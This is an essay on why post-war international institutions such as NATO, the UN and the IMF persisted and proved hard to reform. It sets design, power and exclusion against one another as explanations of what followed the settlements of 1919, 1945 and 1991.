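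These ideas came closest to success in the Charter of Paris, which the CSCE's members signed at their November summit. It committed them to democracy, human rights and the peaceful settlement of disputes, and scheduled regular meetings of their foreign ministers. It also set up three small offices: a secretariat in Prague, a conflict prevention centre in Vienna and an office in Warsaw to support free elections. It gave the CSCE no troops and did not oblige members to defend one another, and decisions still normally required every member's consent.

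In Sarotte's account, Gorbachev never turned his vision into a detailed plan that others could negotiate. NATO already had a treaty, a headquarters, a joint command and American troops. Any government that preferred a pan-European body had to explain who would protect it while that body was being built.

NATO won partly because it was ready, but also because the United States, the strongest state in the negotiation, wanted it to survive and never came close to replacing it. When Kohl and President Bush met at Camp David in February 1990, Bush dismissed the idea of a Soviet say over Germany's membership with "To hell with that!" Capoccia and Kelemen's rule for near misses requires that the alternative was seriously considered. Several European governments did seriously consider it, but the American government, whose decision mattered most, did not.

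Haste also left some of the treaty vague. On the last night in Moscow, the delegations were still arguing over whether NATO forces from outside Germany could enter the former East Germany for exercises. Under the treaty, foreign troops would not be stationed or "deployed" there, and an agreed minute left the meaning of "deployed" to the German government. The later dispute over what Western leaders had promised about NATO's expansion concerns matters the treaty did not address.

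### How Russia took the Soviet seat

The UN Charter names the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics as a permanent member of the Security Council and has no rule for what happens if a permanent member breaks up. In December 1991, governments settled what would happen to the Soviet seat in four days.

On 21 December the members of the new Commonwealth of Independent States declared support for Russia taking over the Soviet Union's UN membership, including the permanent seat. On 24 December the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, wrote to the UN secretary-general that Russia was continuing that membership, and asked for the name "Russian Federation" to replace the old one. The secretary-general circulated the letter, no member objected, and the UN changed the nameplate without a vote or an amendment to its Charter.

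The word "continuing" mattered because a new state has to apply to join the UN, and the Council can reject it, while a state that continues an existing member keeps its place. India set a precedent in 1947 when it kept its membership after partition and Pakistan applied as a new state. Yehuda Blum, a former Israeli ambassador to the UN, argued in 1992 that this reasoning did not fit the Soviet case because the republics had declared that the Soviet Union no longer existed. In his view, its membership had lapsed and Russia should have applied.

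The argument that the Soviet Union's permanent seat on the UN Security Council had lapsed carried some legal force but had no powerful supporters. Accepting it would have forced governments to decide who deserved a permanent seat in 1991, and countries such as Germany, Japan and India might have made a claim. Britain and France had little reason to invite that discussion. The other former Soviet republics had already agreed to Russia's claim, and somebody had to take over responsibility for Soviet treaties and nuclear weapons.

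Other states' consent mattered more than the legal formula. In 1992 Serbia and Montenegro claimed to continue Yugoslavia's UN membership, much as Russia had continued the Soviet Union's. The other former Yugoslav republics objected, and the Security Council and General Assembly refused to let the new state take over the seat automatically.

### If preparation matters, why did the League fail?

The League is the obvious reason not to put much faith in advance planning. Its founders had several drafts, able lawyers and almost a year of preparation, and it still failed to keep the peace. In a note of February 1944, Jebb called the League system "about as perfect as the human mind could derive", but added that it would not work because the great powers could not agree on essentials. Cadogan, who had spent years on League affairs, thought that designing a good machine was the easy part and that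 it was useless without power behind it.

The international lawyer Nigel White cites a similar explanation from before the war. In 1936, C. G. Fenwick blamed the League's failure on conflicting national interests among the great powers.

The Military Staff Committee is good evidence for this view, because it was part of a settlement that lasted. British officials had worked on the idea since 1943, and the Charter gave the committee a clear role. But the great powers could not agree on the forces it would direct, and by 1948 it was effectively defunct. Other parts of the UN that had been similarly prepared kept working because they needed less agreement among the same governments.

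Jebb's complaint would apply even if the United States had joined the League. A defender of planning can fairly reply that the preparation was too narrow, because Wilson had not prepared the Senate to accept the text officials had drafted. But that reply addresses only American membership, not Jebb's complaint.

Friedman's view describes the texts fairly well. Most of the Charter existed before San Francisco, much of the Covenant existed before the commission met, and the institutions extended in 1990 were decades old. But the view is much less useful for prediction, because in each case there were other plans to choose from. Wartime campaigners proposed international courts, the Round Table proposed a constitution and Mitterrand proposed a confederation. Counting only the plans that succeeded would be another case of selection bias.

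Planners can also prepare for their main plan to fail. While the Foreign Office was designing a world organisation in 1944, it was also quietly working on a defence group of Western European states. A paper for the Cabinet argued that Britain should pursue the group whether or not the world organisation succeeded, and that the need would be "immeasurably greater" if the organisation failed. Ehrhardt notes that some historians regard this work as part of the groundwork for NATO.

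## Why the institutions proved hard to change

The UN Charter still provides for a Military Staff Committee, which has had no real work since 1948. It also has clauses about "enemy states", meaning the countries that fought the Allies in the Second World War. Governments resolved at a 2005 summit to delete those clauses but never did. Hardly anyone defends these provisions, but changing them takes more effort than governments have been willing to make.

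### How early choices become costly to reverse

*Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson 2000) illustrates path dependence with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first ball is red, the red share rises from 50 to about 67 per cent. Once the urn holds fifty of each, drawing a red ball raises the red share only from 50 to about 50.5 per cent. Early draws therefore affect the proportions far more than later ones. The proportions eventually settle, but nobody can predict at what level.

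In the urn, the rules make each step more likely to repeat the last. Something else must explain why this happens in institutions. Pierson takes several explanations from Brian Arthur's work on technology and adds others from politics.

Set-up costs are the simplest reason the institutions proved hard to change. They favoured NATO in 1990, because its members had already paid for what a new European security body would have had to build.

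GATT became more valuable to governments as they learned to use it. In 1947 they bargained product by product, mostly in pairs. By the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, the main industrial countries were cutting tariffs across the board by a formula. Governments also developed dispute-settlement procedures that the treaty barely mentioned. A new agreement would have made much of this experience less useful.

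The IMF is more useful to each government when other governments rely on it too. The Paris Club, an informal group of creditor governments, normally reschedules a country's debts only if that country has an IMF programme. Even a rival fund with better rules would start without this advantage. Expectations have a similar effect. The former Soviet republics applied to join the IMF in 1992 partly because everyone expected it to last.

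The permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto changes to its rules. They can therefore block reform even if changing course has not become more disruptive over time. According to Pierson, people make institutions hard to change both to stop rivals from undoing their work later and to make their own promises believable. The second reason is close to Ikenberry's idea of strategic restraint.

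The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that path dependence often leaves people stuck with a bad choice they could have avoided. They argue that investors who see a better long-run option can profit by backing it. Pierson replies that this is much less true of political institutions. Nobody can patent a better design for the Security Council and profit from it, and politicians bear the burden of switching now while their successors get the benefit.

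A harder objection to path dependence is that institutions may last because their members find them useful. That would explain NATO's survival as well as set-up costs do. Path dependence is more convincing when governments would choose something different if they were starting again. They might well recreate the IMF's lending, but it is hard to imagine them creating a Security Council in which Britain and France held two of the five permanent seats.

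The Warsaw Pact shows how little the first three mechanisms can do alone. It had a joint command, shared weapons designs and 36 years of practice, but it dissolved within twenty months of the Berlin Wall's opening. The contrast with NATO fits Ikenberry's view that democracies make institutions last. However, the Soviet Union had kept its allies in the pact by force, which explains their departure at least as well.

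### Amending the UN Charter

Under Article 108 of the UN Charter, an amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of the General Assembly's members. Two-thirds of UN members (129 of 193) must then ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council.

Article 109 provides for a general conference to review the whole Charter. Two-thirds of the Assembly and any nine members of the Council can call one, and no permanent member can veto the decision. But the conference's proposals need the same ratifications as any other amendment, so a permanent member can still block them. The Assembly considered holding such a conference in 1955, but it never took place.

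The Charter has had five amendments, as listed in the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109*.

| Article | Adopted | In force | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | December 1963 | August 1965 | Security Council enlarged from 11 members to 15 |
| 27 | December 1963 | August 1965 | Votes needed for a Council decision raised from 7 to 9 |
| 61 | December 1963 | August 1965 | Economic and Social Council enlarged from 18 members to 27 |
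| 109 | December 1965 | June 1968 | Council votes needed to call a review conference raised from 7 to 9 |
| 61 | December 1971 | September 1973 | Economic and Social Council enlarged from 27 members to 54 |

The permanent members could come to accept changes they had not initially supported. Decolonisation had more than doubled the UN's membership since 1945, and the new states wanted seats. When the Assembly voted to enlarge the Security Council, France and the Soviet Union voted against, and the United States and Britain abstained. Only China, then represented by the government in Taiwan, voted in favour. Yet all five ratified the change within twenty months.

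The Security Council's five permanent members probably saw little reason to offend dozens of new governments over a change that did not affect their vetoes. The change did make them a little more dependent on others, because even when all five agreed, they now needed the votes of four other members to pass a resolution, instead of two.

Later attempts to enlarge the Council have failed. Brazil, Germany, India and Japan have campaigned together for permanent seats since 2004, and African governments want at least two for their continent. A group that includes Italy, Pakistan and Mexico opposes any new permanent members and prefers more elected ones. In September 2024 the United States said it would support two permanent African seats, though without a veto. The Assembly has held formal negotiations on reform since 2009, but by 2026 it had not adopted an amendment.

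No plan for new permanent seats on the Security Council has got through the General Assembly, so no permanent member has ever had to refuse to ratify one. The countries that each plan would leave out have so far kept its supporters short of two-thirds. The veto therefore gets too much of the blame, though it contributes indirectly by making a permanent seat so valuable that regional rivals fight hard to deny one another a place.

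### The American share at the IMF

Each IMF member has a quota, which determines how much it pays in and most of its votes. Every member also gets the same small number of additional votes, so large countries have a slightly smaller share of the votes than of the quotas. According to Ethiopian Business Review's *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November*, the United States has 17.42 per cent of the quotas and 16.49 per cent of the votes.

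Changing quotas at the International Monetary Fund or amending its founding articles requires the support of members with 85 per cent of the votes. All the members other than the United States together have 83.51 per cent, so the United States can block either change alone. No other country can do this, as Japan, in second place, has only about 6 per cent. Several countries could combine to block a change.

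The 1944 agreement required only 80 per cent of the vote to change quotas. In 1969 members raised this to 85 per cent for general reviews, largely because the six countries of the European Community wanted to be able to block changes together. Members extended the higher threshold to all quota changes in 1978. Pierson argues that those in authority can use it to change the rules in their own favour, so a small advantage grows. In this case, a change made largely to give the Europeans a veto also preserved the American one when the American share of the vote later fell below 20 per cent.

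The veto has delayed both of the most recent major reforms. In 2010 the members agreed to give emerging economies more weight. The Express Tribune reported that the changes were expected to take effect in 2012 but that Congress held them up. Congress approved them more than five years after the Fund's governors did, according to Devex's *3 things to know about IMF quota reform*, and they took effect in January 2016.

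In December 2023 the IMF's governors approved a 50 per cent increase in quotas under the Sixteenth General Review. The increase takes effect only if two further conditions are met (IMF 2025). First, members holding 85 per cent of the quotas must consent in writing, which is impossible without the United States because the others hold only 82.58 per cent. Second, some members lend to the Fund through a standing pool of credit, the New Arrangements to Borrow, and those supplying 90 per cent of that credit must agree to reduce it. Any lender that supplies more than a tenth therefore also has a veto.

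The increase would not reduce American influence. The Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* explains that it would leave voting shares unchanged and keep the American veto. Many members wanted to shift shares towards faster-growing economies, but Context.ph reported that they left the change to the next review and asked for possible approaches by June 2025. President Trump's budget request for the 2026 fiscal year asked Congress to approve the increase.

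Congress had not given its approval by April 2026, when the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, told Reuters she was optimistic that it would do so that year. The Fund had extended the deadline for members' consent by six months in November 2025, and it extended it again in May 2026, to November. In October the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the IMF had enough resources and that the United States remained committed to a strong Fund financed mainly by quotas, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026).

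The permanent members of the Security Council took twenty months to ratify an enlargement that four of them had declined to vote for. The IMF quota increase was still waiting for American consent after more than two years, although the American government helped negotiate it and it takes nothing from the United States. The formal threshold allows the United States to hold up a reform, but the explanation for why it does so lies in Congress, whose members gain little at home by voting for money for the IMF.

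### Changing the practice and leaving the text alone

*Life, Death, Inertia, Change* (2020) warns that we miss much of what happens inside international organisations if we count only new members and revised charters. The Security Council's voting rule is an example. Article 27 requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members for any decision that is not procedural. Read literally, this means all five must vote yes. But from 1946 the Council treated a resolution as passed even if a permanent member abstained, and in 1971 the International Court of Justice accepted the practice.

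The veto is narrower in practice than in the text of the UN Charter, because an abstention by a permanent member doesn't block a resolution. A permanent member that dislikes a resolution but doesn't want to be blamed for defeating it can abstain and let it pass. In November 1990 China abstained when the Security Council authorised force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, and the resolution passed, although it would have failed on a literal reading of the Charter.

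China's seat changed hands without an amendment. The Charter gives a permanent seat to "the Republic of China", whose government lost the mainland to the communists in 1949 and moved to Taiwan. On 25 October 1971 the General Assembly voted by 76 to 35, with 17 abstentions, to recognise the People's Republic as China's only lawful representative. The United States campaigned against the change, but no permanent member could veto it because the Assembly treated it as a question of who represented an existing member. The Charter still lists the Republic of China and the Soviet Union as permanent members.

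Political scientists call both cases *conversion*, in which people reinterpret an old rule or put it to a new use. Another pattern is *layering*, in which they add new rules or bodies on top of the old ones. UN peacekeeping, which the Charter does not mention, began this way. In November 1956, after Britain and France had vetoed Council action over their attack on Egypt, the Assembly sent a lightly armed force to supervise the ceasefire.

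GATT shows the usefulness and limits of layering new rules on old ones. Amending its most basic rules required every member's agreement. Most other amendments required the agreement of two-thirds of members and bound only the governments that accepted them. So in 1979 governments wrote separate codes on subjects such as subsidies and technical standards, and each country could choose whether to sign them. By the 1980s, members' obligations depended on which codes they had signed.

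The main trading countries eventually got around the GATT's amendment rule by replacing the agreement, which had been provisional for 47 years. The treaty that created the World Trade Organization put almost all the rules in a single package, and these countries left the old GATT for the new body. A government that refused to follow risked losing its rights in their markets.

Informal change has been easiest when incumbents accepted it or had no veto over the decision. It has not created a new permanent seat on the Security Council, and it is hard to see how it could. Although members can reinterpret a name or a voting rule, they can't easily interpret a list of five countries to include a sixth.

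### How often international organisations die

States founded 561 intergovernmental organisations between 1815 and 2005, of which 218, or 39 per cent, no longer existed in 2015. This count covers bodies with at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets, but excludes those that other international organisations created. An organisation counts as defunct if its members dissolved it, its treaty expired, it merged with another body, a successor replaced it, or it showed no activity for more than ten years.

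The death rate overstates how often cooperation ended. Successors replaced 61 of the dead organisations, and another 40 merged with or joined other bodies. Excluding these, the total falls to 117, or about 21 per cent. The League of Nations counts as dead under this definition, even though the United Nations took over much of its work.

The organisations that ceased to exist had lasted 23 years on average, and about half of them had lasted no more than two decades. But of the 24 organisations founded before 1900, 11 were still operating in 2015.

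The deaths were also concentrated in certain decades. In the 1940s, 29 per cent of existing organisations died, compared with 5 per cent in the 1980s and 18 per cent in the 1990s. *What Kills International Organizations?*, which covers 1815 to 2016, also finds that outside shocks are a leading cause of death. Not all the old institutions survived the settlement of 1991. The Western ones did, but the Warsaw Pact and Comecon, the Soviet bloc's economic organisation, dissolved that year.

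The institutions of 1945 had features associated with survival. Global organisations died much less often than regional ones, and European organisations were about seven times as likely to die as global ones. Bodies with many members also lasted longer, though this may be because successful organisations attract more members. The League was also global and had a broad purpose, so these features did not guarantee survival.

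*The Death of Major International Organizations* finds that major organisations die at considerably lower rates than minor ones, but still identifies 21 that have died since 1815. The difference in rates may arise partly because organisations need time to become major, and those that die early never do.

An international organisation can survive the loss of a few members. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* reports that the risk of death rises with the share of members that withdraw. Even when a region's dominant power leaves, the organisation tends to survive, and many of these powers later return, often after reforms.

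### Surviving without functioning

An organisation can stay open while achieving very little. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) calls such organisations zombies. Gray studied 70 economic organisations between 1948 and 2013, all of which aimed at free trade among their members, and found that about 52 per cent were alive, 38 per cent were zombies and 10 per cent were dead.

Gray classified each organisation in each year as dead, alive or a zombie. An organisation was dead if the *Yearbook of International Organizations* did not list it or described it as inactive. The rest were alive if their members traded at least as much as a standard "gravity" model predicted, and zombies if they traded less. The model predicts trade between two countries from factors such as the size of their economies, the distance between them and a shared language.

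The trade test is rough. A gravity model is fitted to the average, so many groups of countries will fall below its predictions whatever their organisations do. The test can also miss success in other fields. The Economic Community of West African States made little progress on trade, but from 1990 it turned to security and built a peacekeeping system that, according to Gray, is widely regarded as Africa's most effective. In a later policy brief, Gray instead compares an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past record.

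Gray attributes the differences mainly to staff. An organisation is more likely to stay alive if it can attract capable officials and let them act without constant political interference. The Caribbean trade organisation CARICOM put its secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana, when the country was fairly prosperous. As crime and poverty worsened there, the secretariat had trouble filling senior posts.

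Gray's figures cover only economic organisations, most of them regional, so we can't use them to work out how many of the institutions of 1945 are zombies. They do show that an institution's survival is weak evidence that its design still constrains anyone. To show that it does, we would need cases in which a government wanted to do something and either the rules stopped it or it faced consequences for breaking them.

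By that standard, the rules for changing the institutions still work very well. India has wanted a permanent seat on the Security Council for decades without getting one, and the IMF's other members could not put the quota increase into effect without the approval of the US Congress. The rules about how states behave have worked much less well, especially for the Council's permanent members, which can veto any action against themselves. A settlement like that of 1945 can therefore preserve privileges for much longer than the restraint that was supposed to come with them.

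The privileged states can also be stuck with rules they no longer like. The United States had a large trade surplus when governments set up the IMF without Keynes's proposed charge on surplus countries, but it has now run large deficits for decades. In his statement of October 2026, Bessent complained that the Fund was doing too little about global imbalances, including the role of exchange rates, and said it risked "being sidelined" if it did not speak up. But the United States has only 16.49 per cent of the votes, and adding a duty for surplus countries to the Fund's articles would need the support of members with 85 per cent.

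## Whether the designs caused what followed

The League of Nations failed to prevent a second world war within twenty years, and no world war has happened in the eighty years since governments signed the UN Charter. The planners of 1945 may have written better rules, but the two bodies also worked under very different distributions of power. To claim that a design caused what followed is to claim that the later decades would have gone differently if governments had signed different rules while each kept the same armies, factories and money.

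Strong states write the rules and would have shaped events even without them, so the comparison has to hold power fixed. When peace follows the creation of a victor's institutions, the victor's power may explain all of it.

Design, power and exclusion are rival explanations for what followed each settlement. Design means the rules that members agree to follow. Power means how military and economic resources, including nuclear weapons, are divided among states. Exclusion means keeping a defeated or rival state out of the bodies that decide matters affecting it. Exclusion overlaps with the other two, since membership rules are part of a design and only a strong coalition can shut out a great power. Three cases are also too few to separate three causes by counting successes, so it is more useful to ask what each cause would lead us to expect within each case, especially when conditions should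 have improved or worsened.

| | If design mattered most | If power mattered most | If exclusion mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1919 | The League fails where its rules block action | The League fails where strong states are unwilling to act | Germany is hostile while outside the League and calmer once inside |
| After 1945 | Peace depends on the rules of the UN or NATO | Peace depends on deterrence | Peace is most fragile with the Soviet Union, and firm with Germany and Japan |
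| After 1991 | A different security body would have changed Russian policy | Russia gives way while weak and resists as it recovers | Russia's resentment grows as NATO expands without it |

### Why the peace of 1919 broke down

MacMillan (2019), in *The Treaty of Versailles a Hundred Years Later*, accepts that the treaties helped create some of the conditions for war, but thinks Europe had other choices until at least the start of the 1930s. The popular view is that the harsh terms of Versailles ruined Germany, brought the Nazis to power and so led to war. MacMillan traces this view to Keynes and asks what everyone else was doing for twenty years. Hastings, in *Was the Treaty of Versailles really to blame*, reports that scholarly opinion has moved towards MacMillan's position. According to The Conversation's *World War I*, many historians still think the treaty created more problems than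 it solved, which can be true even if it didn't make war inevitable.

The dates support MacMillan. The Nazis won 2.6 per cent of the vote in May 1928, nearly nine years after Germany signed the treaty. They won 18.3 per cent in September 1930 and 37.3 per cent in July 1932, when about six million Germans were out of work. Three weeks before the July election, the creditors agreed at Lausanne to give up most of what Germany still owed. The treaty's terms grew milder as the Nazi vote rose fourteenfold, so something else must have changed.

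By the late 1920s production in most European countries had returned to pre-war levels, and Germany had accepted its western borders in the Locarno agreements of 1925. But the recovery depended on American credit, much of it short-term. Germany borrowed from American lenders and paid reparations to the Allies, who used the money to pay their war debts to the United States. When the lenders pulled out, Germany had to cut spending in the middle of a slump. Reparations therefore did some of their damage indirectly, by leaving Germany more exposed to the Depression.

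Economists disagree about why the Depression was so severe. Charles Kindleberger argued that a stable world economy needs "one stabilizer", and that Britain was no longer able to fill that role and the United States was unwilling to. As Trachtenberg recounts, later economic historians, notably Barry Eichengreen, put more blame on poor cooperation and on the gold standard, which forced countries losing gold to cut spending even in a slump. If Eichengreen is right, the gold standard was a badly designed institution that helped destroy the peace, but governments had rebuilt it in the 1920s, outside the treaties.

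The League's rules look less important, because two disputes involving Greece ended differently under the same Covenant. In August 1923 Italy bombarded and occupied the Greek island of Corfu after gunmen killed an Italian general on Greek soil. Italy denied that the League had any authority in the matter, and a conference of Allied ambassadors settled it by making Greece pay Italy 50 million lire. In October 1925 Greek troops invaded Bulgaria after a shooting on the border. They left when the League's Council told them to, and Greece paid compensation. Italy, unlike Greece, was a great power with a permanent seat on the Council. MacMillan, reviewing Adam Tooze's *The Deluge* in the London Review of Books, lists Corfu among the League's successes in calming disputes, though Bulgaria would have been a better example.

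Italy could not veto the League's response to its invasion of Ethiopia in October 1935, because the votes of the parties to a dispute did not count. The other Council members found that Italy had broken the Covenant, and about fifty states imposed sanctions. The sanctions left out oil, and Britain kept the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships. The rules allowed much stronger action than Britain and France were willing to take, because the two governments hoped for Italian help against Germany and did not want to provoke Mussolini.

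American absence from the League mattered in practice. In February 1936 a League committee of experts reported that an oil embargo could be effective within about three and a half months, but only if the United States held its exports to their normal level, which the American government had no duty to do.

It is hard to say whether the American absence from the League was a failure of design or of power. The United States would have been just as strong inside the League as outside it, and a small change to the Covenant's text, adding Senator Lodge's reservations, would probably have brought it in. But the reservations would have freed Congress from any obligation to defend another member, and in the 1930s Congress was passing laws to keep the country out of foreign wars. A League that included the United States on those terms might have managed an oil embargo, but American troops seem much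 less likely to have fought for Ethiopia or Czechoslovakia.

Tooze gives American power the largest part in his account. He called the American role between the wars an "absent presence", as quoted in the World War One Historical Association's *History Unfolded*. The United States held the Allies' debts and could move the world economy by raising its interest rates, as it did before the slump of 1920, but it would not guarantee France's security. France had already failed to get an international security system from Britain or the United States when the reparations dispute led it to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, in 1923. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, thought "a bit of chaos" might bring the Europeans to their senses.

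MacMillan agrees that closer cooperation among the three wartime partners might have held back Hitler and Mussolini, but thinks Tooze overrates what the United States could do. It was not yet a superpower, and a statement from Wilson could hardly have saved democracy in China or Russia in 1917. MacMillan also cites the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, where the great powers reached an agreement without the League that worked for a time. It limited the largest navies and was followed by ten years of peace in the Pacific.

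Exclusion explains less about Germany than one might expect. Germany joined the League in 1926, with a permanent seat on the Council, and left in 1933 under a government that wanted to overturn the settlement. The theory fits the unstable years before Germany joined and the more hopeful ones that followed, but admission did not prevent what came next. MacMillan's version of the argument is about how the victors treat a defeated country. They can reconcile with it, as they did with France in 1815, or defeat it so thoroughly that nobody doubts the result. In 1919 the Allies did neither, leaving Germans with plenty to resent and free to believe that their army had not lost.

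Russia is better evidence that exclusion made the 1919 settlement unstable. According to the H-France Review (2001), the historian David Stevenson attributes much of the settlement's instability, compared with those of 1815 and 1945, to complications caused by the Russian revolution. The Allies alternated between trying to negotiate with the Bolsheviks and sending troops against them. In 1922 the two excluded powers, Germany and Soviet Russia, made an agreement at Rapallo in Italy, which ruined Lloyd George's plan to bring Russia back into European trade.

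Better rules alone would therefore probably not have saved the League, but a combination of American credit, an American guarantee to France and a less rigid monetary system might have. The New Statesman's *The Deluge* explains that Tooze thinks the idealists were right about how closely countries depended on one another, and that governments failed to act on it. He disagrees with people who see the League's weakness as proof that democratic idealism was naive.

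### The absence of a great-power war after 1945

The United States and the Soviet Union never fought a general war. How much this needs explaining depends on which earlier wars are counted. Between Waterloo in 1815 and the end of the Second World War, great powers fought one another in at least seven wars, or about one every 19 years. If such wars came at random at that rate, the chance of seeing none in the 81 years since 1945 would be just over 1 per cent. But only two of the wars between 1815 and 1945 drew in nearly all the great powers, and at that lower rate the chance of an 81-year gap is about 29 per cent.

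These figures are rough because wars tend to come in clusters. Chinese and American troops also fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, so the peace is shorter if China was already a great power. Still, judging by these figures, the absence of a third world war is weaker evidence for any theory than it first appears. The absence of smaller wars between great powers is more surprising.

The case for crediting the United Nations is weak. Trachtenberg argues that it could work only if the great powers were united, and that by 1946 they were not. It also never had the kind of force behind it that Roosevelt had in mind. In May 1942 Roosevelt told the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that four powers should police the world and that every other country, including France, should disarm. The four would blockade a country that threatened the peace and bomb it if it still refused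 to give way.

Glaser makes a broader argument against crediting the Western institutions. He examines the "liberal international order", the usual name for the American alliances, the open trading system and the UN. Its supporters say it works through five mechanisms:

- Democracies trust one another and keep their commitments.
- Weaker states accept the leading state's authority as legitimate.
- Institutions bind the leading state.
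- Trade makes war too expensive.
- Countries that join the world economy gradually become democracies.

These mechanisms hardly applied to the Soviet Union, so if the order kept the peace, it must have done so indirectly, by making the Western side stronger. Glaser thinks more familiar causes are enough to explain the peace. Nuclear weapons made it easier to deter an attack than to profit from one, NATO was strong enough to make Soviet aggression unattractive, and with only two main powers, each could easily see whom it had to balance.

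Nuclear weapons are the most obvious difference from 1919, but they cannot explain the first four years after 1945, when the Soviet Union had none. Exhaustion is a better explanation for that period. Nuclear weapons also do not always prevent fighting between states that have them. Soviet and Chinese troops clashed on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought in the mountains of Kashmir in 1999. Both conflicts stayed small, as deterrence theory would predict.

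Nuclear weapons also nearly caused a war in Europe, because the Soviet Union feared that West Germany would acquire them, a fear central to Trachtenberg's history. President Eisenhower had wanted Western Europe to defend itself, and the French and West German leaders, de Gaulle and Adenauer, liked the idea too. But an independent Western Europe would have needed a nuclear-armed West Germany, which the understanding of 1963 ruled out. American troops had to stay because the West Germans could not fully defend themselves.

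This account gives NATO a larger role than Trachtenberg's general scepticism about institutions suggests. The understanding with Moscow required American troops to stay for decades, and West Germany had to believe that they would. Trachtenberg grants that NATO made this easier. A promise by the United States alone, even with soldiers in Germany, would have been less credible than a treaty among many countries, including ones as small as Luxembourg and Iceland. This was an effect of the design itself, because American power would have been the same with or without the treaty.

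NATO did much less to restrain the United States. The American government set up a separate military command in Europe so that it could act alone if the allies hesitated. During the Berlin Crisis it consulted Britain and France but was ready to go ahead without them. The Europeans did defeat several American plans, including one for rapid German rearmament in 1950 and one for a joint European army, which the French parliament rejected in 1954. Trachtenberg attributes these defeats to the Europeans' political importance, since the United States could not build a counterweight to Soviet power in Europe without them.

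Glaser adds that at the start of the alliance, Britain and France, which had the most to fear from a German revival, could have tried to contain it with a purely European institution. They did not think that would be strong enough, and they wanted the United States involved because they trusted American power more than rules.

The Allies also treated the losers differently than in 1919. They demanded unconditional surrender, occupied Germany and Japan, and then helped both recover. West Germany joined NATO in 1955. But the Soviet Union, a rival great power, stayed outside the Western institutions for the whole Cold War, and no general war broke out. Excluding a rival may make relations worse, but deterrence can still keep the peace.

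### What happened when fixed exchange rates ended

Historians rarely see an institution end while power stays roughly the same. The end of the Bretton Woods exchange-rate system comes close. The major currencies began to float between 1970 and 1975, and the United States was about as strong at the end of that period as at the start.

The Bretton Woods monetary system operated in full for less than thirteen years, from December 1958, when European countries made their currencies convertible, to August 1971, when President Nixon stopped foreign governments from exchanging dollars for gold. Western Europe's rapid growth was already well under way by 1958, and most economists attribute it mainly to countries catching up after two wars and a depression.

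Fixed exchange rates had a basic weakness that gave governments a standing reason to limit trade, although the system was meant to encourage it. If prices rose faster in one country than in its trading partners, it would import more, export less and run short of reserves. It could solve the problem by devaluing, but governments found that humiliating, and the United States found it hardest because other countries held dollars as if they were gold. So governments restricted imports and the movement of capital instead.

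Robert Roosa, a former US Treasury official, warned in 1967 that floating exchange rates would build a wall of uncertainty around every country and bring back the economic warfare of the 1930s. Milton Friedman predicted that floating rates would make trade freer. Trachtenberg compares the predictions with a common measure of openness, exports plus imports as a percentage of GDP.

| | 1960 | 1969 | After floating |
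|---|---|---|---|
| World | 22.45 | 23.75 | 61.49 at the peak in 2008 |
| United States | 9.1 | 10.5 | 20.5 about ten years later, 31 at the peak in 2011 |

Roosa was plainly wrong, but it is less clear how much of the rise Friedman's argument explains. The price of oil roughly quadrupled in 1973–74, which increased the value of trade even where its volume had not changed. Governments were also still cutting tariffs under GATT, and container ships were making transport much cheaper. The figures show that world trade did not need fixed exchange rates, but they do not show that ending them caused most of the increase.

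Trachtenberg has similar doubts about GATT's early years. He cites the economist Douglas Irwin, who found that the agreement did not liberalise trade especially quickly in the decade after 1947 and called it "an effective supporting actor" in Europe's recovery.

The same episode counts against another of Trachtenberg's conclusions, that institutions hardly limited the United States. He describes how American officials in the 1960s felt trapped by their promise to sell gold. They restricted investment abroad, asked allies not to cash in their dollars, and had to consider the balance of payments when deciding how many troops to keep overseas. George Shultz, the Treasury secretary who managed the change to floating rates, said he wanted the United States to regain "some of the freedom of action" that other countries had. Ikenberry is therefore right that rules can bind a leading power, since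 an institution restricted the strongest state for more than a decade. But the United States left when the burden became too great, as his critics would expect.

The IMF survived because its members gave it other work, lending to countries in financial trouble and monitoring their policies. In 1978 members amended its articles to permit floating exchange rates. Its survival is weak evidence about whether the original design was good for the world economy, since the fixed rates that Roosa and others considered essential had gone.

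### NATO and Russia after 1991

On 9 February 1990 the American secretary of state, James Baker, asked Gorbachev whether he would prefer a united Germany outside NATO, with no American troops, or inside it, with an assurance that NATO's jurisdiction would not move "one inch" to the east. Gorbachev said that any extension of NATO's zone would be unacceptable, and Baker agreed. Kohl gave Gorbachev a similar assurance the next day.

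Nobody turned these remarks into a written agreement. Taken literally, they made little sense, because a united Germany could not be wholly in NATO if the alliance stopped at the old border between East and West Germany. Within weeks the White House replaced Baker's wording with a proposal for a "special military status" for East Germany.

The treaty of September 1990 followed that proposal. It let NATO's protection extend to the former East Germany, subject to the limits on foreign troops, and had no clause about Poland, Hungary or any other country further east.

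Historians interpret the same records differently. Mark Kramer argued in *The Myth of a No-NATO-Enlargement Pledge to Russia* (2009) that the talks concerned only Germany and that Gorbachev neither asked for nor received a promise about other countries. In February 1990 the Warsaw Pact still existed, so few people were thinking about Polish membership of NATO. Joshua Shifrinson replied in *Deal or No Deal?* (2016) that diplomats often rely on informal assurances. He thinks American officials repeatedly led Soviet leaders to expect that NATO would not expand, while planning to keep their options open.

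Mary Sarotte's position lies between these. In *Not One Inch* (2021) she accepts that Western leaders raised the idea of a limit on NATO and that Gorbachev failed to get it in writing, but she stresses that Moscow signed and ratified a treaty that allowed the alliance to move east, and took German money in connection with it. Gorbachev's statements support parts of each reading. In 2014 he told an interviewer that NATO expansion had not been discussed in those years, but that the expansion violated the spirit of the assurances he had received.

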